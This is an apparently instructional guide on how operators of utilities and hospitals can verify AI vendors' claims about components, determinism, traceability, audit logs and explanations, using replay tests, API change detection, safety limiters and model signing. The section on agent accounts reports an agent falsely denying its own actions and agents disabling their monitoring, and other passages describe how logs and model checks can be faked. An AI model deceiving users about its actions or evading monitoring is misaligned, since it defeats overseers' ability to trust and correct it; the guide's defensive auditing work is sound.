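| Entry | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|
| Software libraries and versions | Scan the installed product and compare |
| Model file | Recompute its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file does |
| Outside services the product calls | Watch its network traffic during a trial |
| Base model that the vendor adapted | Look up the developer's card and license; proving that the product really derives from it usually takes a specialist with access to its parameters |
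| Training datasets | Ask for records of where the data came from; the model itself rarely reveals this |

The first two checks require a copy of the product on the buyer's own hardware. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the buyer sees a name and version number but has no file to fingerprint. The SBOM is then another statement by the vendor, and it goes out of date at the next update. It is still useful, because the buyer can more easily hold the vendor to a precise statement.

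An SBOM can also expose contradictions. If the vendor has stated that no operating data leaves the plant but the SBOM lists a language model hosted by another company, either the statement or the SBOM needs correcting. The buyer can discover this in an afternoon without running the product.

### Questionnaires and who checks the answers

A buyer that receives no documents, or poor ones, can send the vendor a questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers a free template called the AI FactSheet. Vendors fill it in with details of training and test data, performance, bias, robustness, and the conditions in which the system works well or badly. The last item is especially useful to a utility, because vendors rarely mention in sales brochures where their systems work badly. A city-owned water company can use the form unchanged,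 and a private one can easily adapt it.

Hospitals can consult a 2026 guide to the risks of AI from outside suppliers, published by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which the US health industry works with government on security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a longer questionnaire for AI services and lets vendors post their answers in a public registry. At the registry's basic level, vendors assess themselves.

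All of these forms need checking, because the vendor's own staff fill them in, sometimes copying answers from an earlier customer's form. There is little public evidence of how often the answers are true. The buyer can at least check a sample, perhaps by asking for the test report or log behind five important answers. A missing record is a reason to look harder at the rest. Independent certificates can replace some of this checking.

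A pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, suggests how much a buyer may find if it checks. In six states, AI vendors are helping the Medicare agency decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports, from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared inaccurate. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human reviewers raised that to 84 percent. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved, a figure that no vendor could have supplied in a questionnaire completed before launch.

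### The health-records rule

US hospitals have had a legal right to much of this information since January 2025. Developers of certified health-records software who include a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to show users 31 "source attributes". These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The descriptions must be in plain language, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule set no minimum performance. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that it left users to determine whether a tool was valid and effective.

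The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, proposed in late 2025 to drop these "model card" requirements and did so in a final rule released on 26 October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removed only 14 and revised seven. It still removed the source attributes, along with a requirement that developers apply risk management to their predictive tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

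ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC also said at the proposal stage that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total doesn't show how much the cards cost.

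Most of the public comments opposed the change. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Other commenters answered the point about clinicians by saying that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, who need the information before a tool goes live. This is the stronger argument for buying decisions, since a doctor in the middle of a shift can't do much with a description of training data. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, so only the discrimination rule remains for them.

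A hospital should save a copy of the attributes its software now displays before the duty to display them lapses, and ask for the same 31 items in future purchases. These items also make a good free checklist for buyers in other sectors. For example, a water company can ask who paid for a leak-detection model and how the vendor validated it, as a hospital can for a sepsis alert.

### What vendors withhold, and what they may offer instead

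Vendors often have real reasons to refuse to disclose information. Details of training data and methods may be trade secrets, and a list of components can help an attacker who knows a flaw in one of them. Training records may contain another customer's confidential data. Developers also face copyright lawsuits, which gives them a reason to say little about where their data came from. Sometimes the vendor doesn't know the answer because its own supplier hasn't provided it.

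Most of these objections concern who sees the information, so the buyer can often get it on narrower terms. The vendor could show its SBOM under a confidentiality agreement, or let the buyer's engineers read test reports on the vendor's premises without taking copies. It could summarize its training data by equipment type, age and region without naming the customers who supplied it. If the vendor won't reveal its test cases, it could run the buyer's while the buyer watches and withholds the correct answers. An outside tester could examine the parts the vendor won't show a customer.

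Buyers have reason to keep asking for information even when a vendor first says no. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of nearly 17 of the 100 indicators. A small utility has less influence than a prominent public ranking, so it may do better by sending a joint questionnaire with other utilities that buy the same product.

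## Testing a claim that the system is deterministic

After reading the vendor's documents, a buyer can start testing the product. Vendors use "deterministic" to mean four different things, and a product can meet one definition but not the other three. This makes determinism harder to test than it looks, though it may still be the easiest claim to start with, because the buyer only has to send the same input more than once.

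| What "deterministic" may mean | Access that can refute it | Access that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The same input always gives the same output | Black-box | Configuration, to confirm that the tested settings are the ones in service |
| The answer always arrives by a deadline | Black-box, plus a clock | Configuration and design documents that show the slowest possible case |
| The model version is frozen | Black-box, through statistical tests | A copy of the model file, or the logs of the company that hosts it |
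| Commands to equipment stay inside fixed limits | Black-box access to the device or code that enforces the limits | That device's code or wiring, and the network settings around it |

The top row describes determinism in the strict sense. Control engineers often use the word to mean that the system always meets its deadline, since a correct command that reaches a breaker too late is useless. Before paying for any tests, the buyer should get the vendor to state in writing which kind of determinism it is promising.

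### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, then usually picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. The scores themselves can change from run to run, so this setting does not prove that a system is deterministic, though vendors sometimes offer it as proof.

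The cause is rounding. Computers hold these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a long sum therefore depends on which numbers the computer adds first, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

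0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it disappears. In the lower line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, published this explanation in September 2025. It traces the variation that users see through these steps:

1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch.
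2. The software on its graphics processors (GPUs) divides up each sum in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. In an illustration by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, the same four numbers are added as (a + b) + (c + d) when a request runs alone, and from left to right when it runs with three others.
3. The different order changes the rounding, and so the last digits of the scores.
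4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the other one may now come out on top.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can go a different way.

Other users' requests affect the size of the batch, though none of their text leaks into the answer. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its server is deterministic, because an identical batch gives identical results. But a customer who controls only one request in the batch will still see different answers to the same request. The vendor may not have noticed this if it tested on an idle server.

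Most of the visible difference between two runs comes after the first changed token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost nothing matched after it. A product that returns a short fault code should therefore vary less often than one that writes a page of analysis.

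Different hardware can also change the order of additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all at temperature zero. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of the variation but takes more memory and time.

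Finally, the company that hosts the model may change the model or its instructions without telling anyone. The same input can then produce different outputs, even if rounding is carefully controlled.

### The 2025 experiment and the cost of the fix

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 continued with "New York City".

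The company then replaced the GPU routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the server slower, because it can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without it, 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Later measurements vary widely:

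- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent.
- Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output, in a batch of 11, cut the whole server's speed from 931 tokens a second to about 415.
- Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent of a server's capacity. In one case a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4.

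Zhao and colleagues' own method keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy work. It cut the time for that step to 32.6 milliseconds. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the hardware or the version of the GPU routines.

By late 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, each had a deterministic mode that was off by default but that a vendor could switch on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the mode as a beta version in November 2026. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that a fixed "seed" also makes the random choices repeatable, so a product can be deterministic without running at temperature zero.

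Switching the mode on may not be enough. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four deterministic configurations of the two programs by comparing the models' scores bit by bit. Three of the four matched every time with Llama 3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3-4B. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1, but the only Gemma model on it is a Gemma 2 model. A buyer should therefore ask whether the list covers the exact model in the product. The bit-by-bit comparison was stricter than most buyers need, since a tiny difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged.

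### A replay test

Suppose a power company wants to test a tool that diagnoses turbine faults, and the vendor has agreed that the same record must always produce the same fault and the same repair. The company could proceed like this:

1. **Choose the inputs.** Take 200 past fault records, including long ones and some where engineers found the diagnosis hard to make. Near-ties between two answers are the likeliest to flip.
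2. **Fix everything else.** Write down the model version, settings and instructions, and freeze any manuals that the product looks things up in. Have the vendor turn off caching, because a product that stores its first answer and returns it again will pass whatever the model does. If repeats come back much faster than the first run, a cache may still be on.
3. **Vary the load.** Run each record on a quiet system, then again while sending many other requests of different lengths. On a shared cloud service the company can't control the load, so it should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.
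4. **Vary the day and the machine.** Repeat the runs on several days, after a restart and on the backup server.
5. **Compare hashes.** Strip out timestamps and request numbers, compute a cryptographic hash of each output and count the different hashes for each record. Hash the fault and repair separately from the full text.

If the hashes of the fault or repair differ for any record, the claim is false. If only the full text differs, the vendor has kept the agreed promise, but it can't advertise identical output.

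LMSYS used a similar design to check SGLang. It ran the same prompt in batches of different sizes, mixed short and long prompts, and sent prompts that began with the same text. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one output. SGLang includes these tests, so a vendor that uses SGLang can run them in front of the buyer.

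Finding no mismatches is weaker evidence of determinism than it seems. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 runs took the rarer path at the 103rd token. If the answers had ended there, a test of 50 runs would have missed the rarer version about two times in three, since 0.992⁵⁰ is about 0.67. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester would need about 375 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. More runs in the same quiet hour add little, because they probably share the same batch size. The test also provides no evidence about hardware the company didn't try. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different outputs, so a pass on the vendor's test server may not hold on the buyer's.

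To replay an agent, the buyer also has to record the state of the plant and reproduce it in a simulator.

### Checking that a remote model hasn't changed

A buyer of a cloud service has no model file to hash, but it can still check the service's answers for signs that the model has changed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. In one case, the public log confirmed that the provider had redirected customers to an entirely different model. Changes can also be accidental. According to the same paper, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went unnoticed for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one of its models.

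Most services give varying answers to the same prompt, so a single different answer proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference, such as the tester's own copy of a downloadable model, then counts how many characters match, position by position, between pairs of answers. If answers from different sources match noticeably less than answers from the same source, the two sources are probably not running the same model in the same way.

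With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as storing the model at lower precision, 77 percent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's original about as much as a completely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Newer methods cost even less. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on models choosing some answers more often than others when asked to pick a number or a color. The test sends a service five such questions, 50 times each, and compares the pattern of answers with a stored one. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost at most five cents. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on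 which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, since even a slight change to the model will change which one is more likely. They estimate that hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service.

These tests have limits that matter a great deal to an operator:

- **The cause stays unknown.** A changed instruction or setting can look just like a changed model. An OT vendor usually adds its own instructions and manuals, so its product will differ from the bare model even if the vendor is honest. The buyer should compare the product with its own earlier answers instead.
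- **Small changes may escape.** Gao and colleagues' test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of some swaps within the Llama family.
- **A dishonest provider can cheat.** It may recognize the test questions and send only those to the promised model. Prompts that look like the buyer's normal work are harder to spot.
- **A pass certifies nothing.** *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against reading one as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

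A deterministic system would be much easier to check. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the model, software and hardware are fixed and the results are repeatable, a checker can rerun a request once and look for an exact match. Few cloud services meet those conditions, so a buyer also needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates.

### Guaranteed response time

A control system depends on the slowest response, but vendors tend to quote the average. Suppose an AI controller has to set a pump's speed once a second and has 200 milliseconds to respond. A buyer can't tell from an average of 80 milliseconds how often it takes 300. Responses can be delayed by other requests or a congested network, and a language model also takes longer when it writes more.

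The buyer should time the whole path, from the sensor reading to the command's arrival at the pump, when the plant is busiest. It should record the slowest response and the share of responses that missed the deadline. But measurement alone can't establish a guarantee. Collecting a million consecutive responses would take about 12 days. Even if all of them were on time, the 3/*n* rule would only support a rate below 3 late responses per million, which allows about 95 a year.

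To guarantee a response time, the vendor has to show from the design how long each step can take at worst. It might reserve hardware for the product and cap output length. A simpler option is a watchdog timer, a conventional device that hands control to a fallback whenever an answer is late. The guarantee then depends on the timer and the fallback, which the buyer can test by delaying the model's answers, cutting the connection and stopping the model halfway through a reply.

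The buyer should run the timing test and the replay test with the same settings, because a vendor that turns on deterministic mode to pass the replay test may slow the product enough to fail the timing test.

### The safety envelope

Instead of relying on the AI model to produce only safe commands, an operator can also add a safety envelope, a set of hard limits that conventional code or hardware enforces outside the model. The model proposes a command, and a limiter passes it on, changes it or blocks it. For the pump, the limits might be a maximum speed of 1,200 revolutions per minute (rpm), a maximum change of 50 rpm per minute, and no start while the inlet valve is closed.

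This limiter is much easier to check than the model because it has far fewer possible inputs. If speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 3,000, there are about 18 million combinations of current speed, requested speed and valve position, and a computer can run the limiter's code on all of them. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives over 16 billion possible two-token inputs alone.

To test the limiter, engineers feed it forbidden commands at the point where the model's commands normally enter. That way they don't have to coax the model into misbehaving. They should start on a test bench or with the pump disconnected, and write down the correct response to each command beforehand:

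| Command | Correct response |
|---|---|
| 1,201 rpm | Hold at 1,200 or refuse, as the specification states |
| 1,100 rpm, when the pump is running at 700 | Speed up by no more than 50 rpm a minute |
| Start, with the inlet valve closed | Refuse |
| A blank, a word or the value "not a number" | Refuse and raise an alarm |
| A valid command that is an hour old | Refuse |
| No command at all | Switch to the conventional controller after the set time |

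The "not a number" case catches a common programming mistake. Floating-point arithmetic uses this value for undefined results, and the computer treats any "greater than" comparison with it as false. A limiter that blocks only speeds greater than 1,200 will therefore let the value through.

The engineers should also look for a way around the limiter. They can use the computer that runs the model to try to command the pump directly and to change the limits. Both attempts should fail. The engineers should then cut power to the limiter and confirm that the pump goes to a safe state.

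Even a perfect limiter enforces only the limits its designers specified. A pump running at a permitted speed can still drain a tank overnight, so the envelope needs to limit the tank's level as well as the pump's speed. The limiter also depends on its sensors. If the valve sensor is stuck on "open", the limiter will allow a start it should refuse. Commands well within the limits can still waste energy or wear out equipment.

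### Consistently wrong

Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism does not require a system to be correct or to finish. A system that always gives the same wrong answer meets the definition, and so does one that never answers.

If the turbine tool mistakes a misaligned shaft for a worn bearing, it may do so in all 50 runs of the record, and at every power station that uses the same version. Engineers who rerun the diagnosis to check it will get the same answer and may take it as confirmation. A consistent error is at least easier for the vendor to reproduce and fix.

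Making a product deterministic can hide a useful warning. When repeated runs give different diagnoses, the model probably had two nearly equal candidates, and an engineer should investigate. Deterministic mode gives the same candidate every time, with no more evidence for it. The power company should therefore reuse its 200 records to compare each diagnosis with the fault engineers found when they opened the turbine.

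## Testing a claim that decisions can be traced

Replaying inputs shows how a product behaves today. After an accident or a complaint, the operator needs to know what the product did last winter, and that depends on the records. A vendor that promises "full traceability" may have any of four kinds of record in mind:

| Record | Question it answers | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | What did the product receive and recommend at 6:00 on 14 January? | Pick a past output and ask for its entry |
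| Data lineage | Which data did this model learn from, and where did the data come from? | Pick a batch of data the operator supplied and ask which versions learned from it |
| Version history | Which model, instructions and settings were in service that day, and who approved them? | Pick a date and compare the answer with the operator's own maintenance diary |
| Links from requirements to tests | Which test covers the requirement to raise an alarm when a data feed stops? | Pick ten requirements and ask for test results on the installed version |

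Software developers tend to use "traceability" to mean the event log, while safety engineers often use it to mean the links between requirements and tests. A vendor can keep excellent records of one kind and none of the others. The requirement-to-test links help show whether anyone tested for a failure, but reconstructing an output requires the other three kinds of record.

### What a log entry must hold

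To reconstruct an output, someone has to run the same calculation again, so the log must contain or point to everything that went into it. For products built on language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists the model version, prompt templates, generation settings, lookup configuration and approvals. According to the paper, companies often scatter this information across development tools, configuration files and email threads. For utilities, T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* adds the action the AI proposed, the operator's decision and confirmation that the action took place.

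Consider a tool that predicts storm outages for an electricity company. A predictive model forecasts the number of outages in each district a day ahead, and a language model turns the forecast into a briefing that recommends how many repair crews to send. One entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 06:00, from a synchronized clock |
| Input | The midnight weather forecast, tree-trimming records and a list of power lines |
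| Retrieved documents | Storm staffing manual, version 7 |
| Model and prompt version | Forecasting model 4.2, the exact version of the language model, and prompt 31 |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed and alarm thresholds |
| Output | 38 outages, six crews and the full text of the briefing |
| Human action | The dispatcher sent four crews at 06:40 |

Each log entry has to include the details of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires a log to record the action requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. In a substation, an entry that reads "open breaker" is little use without the breaker's number. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but according to Zhao it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

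Security advice can conflict with the need to reconstruct an AI output. T&D World recommends destroying the AI process after each request so that no sensitive grid data remains in it. If the log disappears too, nobody can reconstruct the output. The utility can avoid this by having the product write each log entry to the utility's own protected storage before the process ends.

### Hash-chained logs

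When vendors call a log "immutable" or "tamper-proof", they often mean that it uses a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, gives a typical design. Each row has a sequence number and a hash computed from its own content and the previous row's hash:

hash of row 500 = H(hash of row 499, 500, content of row 500)

If someone edits row 500, its stored hash no longer matches its content. If they recompute that hash, row 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A checker can recompute the whole chain and report the first missing number, broken link or altered row.

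But anyone who controls the whole log can change a row and rewrite every later one to match, producing a false history that passes the check. They can also cut off the newest rows, leaving a shorter but valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more broadly that if the operator controls the log, others still have to trust the operator, and it proposes outside timestamping as a remedy. A cheaper option is for the vendor to send the buyer the latest hash every night. If the vendor later rewrites or removes any row up to that point, the chain will no longer match the buyer's hash.

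A valid chain can also be missing its data. The aiAuthZ system erases the stored data from old rows but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. This is a sensible way to limit how long a company holds personal data, but a buyer who sees "chain valid" may be unable to reconstruct the older decisions.

A chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a wind sensor sticks at 12 miles per hour, the log will preserve the wrong reading, and a rerun will reproduce the wrong forecast. The electricity company should compare a sample of logged inputs with another source, such as the weather service's archive.

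*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit by making the software around a coding agent write false records. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

### Why an agent's own account is not a log

An agent will usually write a plausible summary when asked what it did, but the summary is also model output and can be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied its own actions to a user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

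The software that passes messages between the model and its tools normally writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that this software was the only writer of the log in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by that same software.

Such logs can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the software rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped requests for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

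Comparing a record with a second one revealed alterations much more reliably than reading it closely. When the researchers altered records on purpose, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 percent. The researchers also kept a second record outside the agent's software, at the points where the software called the model and acted on its surroundings. In one set of runs, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

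Plants often have a second record, because a controller or historian may log each command that reaches the equipment. The buyer should compare this record with the agent's log, looking for commands missing from the agent's log and for entries with no matching command. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passed every check and listed three emails, but the mail server had delivered four. The comparison covers only commands that pass through the second system, so the buyer also has to confirm that the agent has no other route to the equipment.

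Evidence that a person approved an action also needs to come from outside the agent. A record in the agent's own chat window that a dispatcher clicked "yes" doesn't meet that requirement. Zhao recommends that a separate authorization system record the exact details of the action and who approved it before the agent carries it out. That record still can't show how well the dispatcher understood the request.

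### Signed models and data lineage

A log entry that names "model 4.2" is useful only if the file with that name is the one the vendor released. Buyers can check this if the model is signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher lists a hash for every file in the model, then signs the list with a private key. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them. If anyone has changed a parameter or swapped a listed configuration file, the check fails.

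A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It also warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. It therefore recommends signing as early as possible and verifying again just before the product loads the model. Signing keys can also be stolen. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a service that uses short-lived certificates and records signings in a public log, where a company can notice a signature it didn't authorize.

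The basic tools are ready to use. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's free signing tool in April 2025, and the format followed in June. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. By May 2026 the tool had reached version 1.1.1 and could use keys held in special hardware (OpenSSF, *model-signing*).

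An OT vendor that fine-tunes or quantizes a signed model produces new files that the original signature doesn't cover, so the buyer should ask for the vendor's signature on the final files as well as the developer's on the original. With a cloud service, the buyer has no files to check. Signatures on individual outputs could help, but Sharif writes in a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Sharif was proposing such a system and so had a reason to stress the gap.

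Publishers can also sign statements about data lineage, such as which dataset they used to train a model. The signature proves who made the statement, which is useful in a dispute, but it does not prove that the statement is true. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described standard fields for training data as future work.

The buyer can test the part of the lineage it knows about. Suppose the electricity company sent the vendor three years of outage reports and later corrected the cause in 200 of them. The company can ask which model versions the vendor trained on the uncorrected reports and when it retrained. A vendor with good lineage records can answer with dataset versions and dates.

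### The reconstruction drill

The most direct test of traceability is to ask the vendor to reproduce past outputs from records alone. The electricity company could run the drill like this:

1. List the past year's outputs and pick 20 with a random number generator. The list should come from the company's own records if possible, because the vendor's may have gaps.
2. Give the vendor two days. It may use stored records, but not its staff's memories or the current version of the product.
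3. Agree on what counts as a match. Here it might be the same number of outages and crews, since the wording of a briefing can vary for the reasons that apply to any replay.
4. Watch the vendor load the recorded version and inputs and run them. Otherwise it could simply copy the old output from the log.
5. Score each output as reproduced, different or impossible to rerun, and write down the cause of every failure.

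Zhao would call a claim about an agent's conduct undecidable if a lost record makes it impossible to tell whether the agent broke a rule. But in this drill, a lost record counts as a failure, because the vendor promised to have the records.

An invented result shows the usual causes:

| Outputs | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Reproduced | |
| 3 | Different number of outages | The log held a link to the weather forecast instead of a copy |
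| 2 | Impossible to rerun | The company hosting the language model had retired that version |
| 1 | Different number of crews | Someone at the vendor had edited the prompt without giving it a new version number |
| 1 | Impossible to rerun | The vendor's system deleted logs after 11 months |

The forecast for 14 January was one of the three that gave a different number of outages when rerun, 31 instead of the original 38. The weather service had replaced its midnight forecast with a later one under the same file name, so the link in the log led to the wrong data. A stored hash would have revealed the replacement, but a correct rerun required a stored copy of the original data.

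The vendor can also fix the other failures fairly simply, by putting a hash of the full prompt in every log entry and keeping logs long enough for the buyer's investigations and audits. The hosted model is harder to deal with because the vendor can't rerun a version once the model's owner retires it. The buyer should ask for advance notice of retirement and have its most important cases rerun before then.

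A single failure disproves a claim of full traceability. If the vendor reconstructs all 20 outputs, the buyer can conclude only that the share the vendor can't reconstruct is probably below about 14 percent. Failures tend to cluster around changes, so the buyer could add a few outputs from the days after an update and some of the oldest outputs it might need, and score them separately.

A successful rerun confirms which inputs and model version produced the forecast of 38 outages, but it doesn't explain why the model arrived at that number. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in audit trails, which establish the order of events but not their causes.

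### Is an audit after the fact too late?

Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, argues in the trade publication Utility Dive that auditing past decisions comes too late for grid compliance. By October 2028, a mandatory standard will require utilities to monitor their internal networks for signs of attack. In Swidey's example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool dismisses 9,500 of them. By the time an auditor asks about one of those dismissals, the vendor may have retrained the model three times. Swidey wants the tool to make a tamper-proof record of every decision as it happens, and a separate system to challenge each one before it becomes final.

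The standard itself, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, requires less. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, requires utilities to have documented processes for detecting and evaluating anomalies. Utilities must keep data on activity they judge anomalous at least until they have dealt with it, and protect that data from unauthorized changes. They don't have to keep data unrelated to detected anomalies, and NERC's examples of evidence don't include a trace of the calculation behind each dismissal.

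The evidence a utility needs depends largely on how its own written process defines a detected anomaly. If all 10,000 flags count, the AI tool is evaluating anomalies, and the utility needs evidence of how the tool does so. If only the remaining 500 count, the utility may not have to keep any records on the other 9,500.

Swidey is right that nobody can recover a record that the tool never made, but basic records take little storage. Three years of 10,000 events a day comes to about 11 million records, which at 10 kilobytes each would fit on a laptop at 110 gigabytes. Full copies of the network traffic would need far more space. If the utility also archives every model version, an auditor can rerun the old model on the saved input even after the tool has been retrained.

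Challenging every decision would take much more work. A second system would have to process all 10,000 events, and people would have to review every case where the two systems disagreed. This could delay a real alert, and the second system might also miss the same things as the first.

Sampling takes less work but provides weaker evidence. If analysts reviewed 300 randomly chosen dismissals and found no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, which still allows up to 95 wrong dismissals a day. A utility could reasonably log everything, review a sample, and reserve the immediate second check for events on its most critical networks, such as those that control protective relays.

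## Testing explanations, and the history of explainability-washing

Records can show what a product did, but not why. Vendors offer explanations for that, but a reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether it reflects what drove the output or is merely plausible. Explainability-washing means presenting explanations as evidence of transparency or safety when they don't show how the system decides. A vendor can do this innocently if it trusts the tool that produces its explanations.

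### How the common tools make an explanation

Most explanation tools are post hoc, meaning they examine a finished model from outside. The two best known for predictive models, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods, which divide the credit for one output among the model's inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how both work.

Suppose a model puts a transformer's risk of failure at 82 percent. LIME would explain the score like this:

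1. Make many altered copies of the transformer's record by adding random noise to the readings.
2. Have the model score each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum of the readings to those scores, giving the most importance to copies close to the original.
4. Report the readings with the largest weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimizes

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

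Here *f* is the model, each *x′* is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many readings. The user sees the weights in *g*, which only approximates the model near one record.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among players. It adds the readings in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score when it joins. Suppose the model gives a typical transformer a risk of 10 percent, one with only high acetylene 30 percent, one with only high ethylene 20 percent, and one with both 80 percent. The shares, in percentage points, are:

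Acetylene: ((30 − 10) + (80 − 20)) ÷ 2 = 40

Ethylene: ((20 − 10) + (80 − 30)) ÷ 2 = 30

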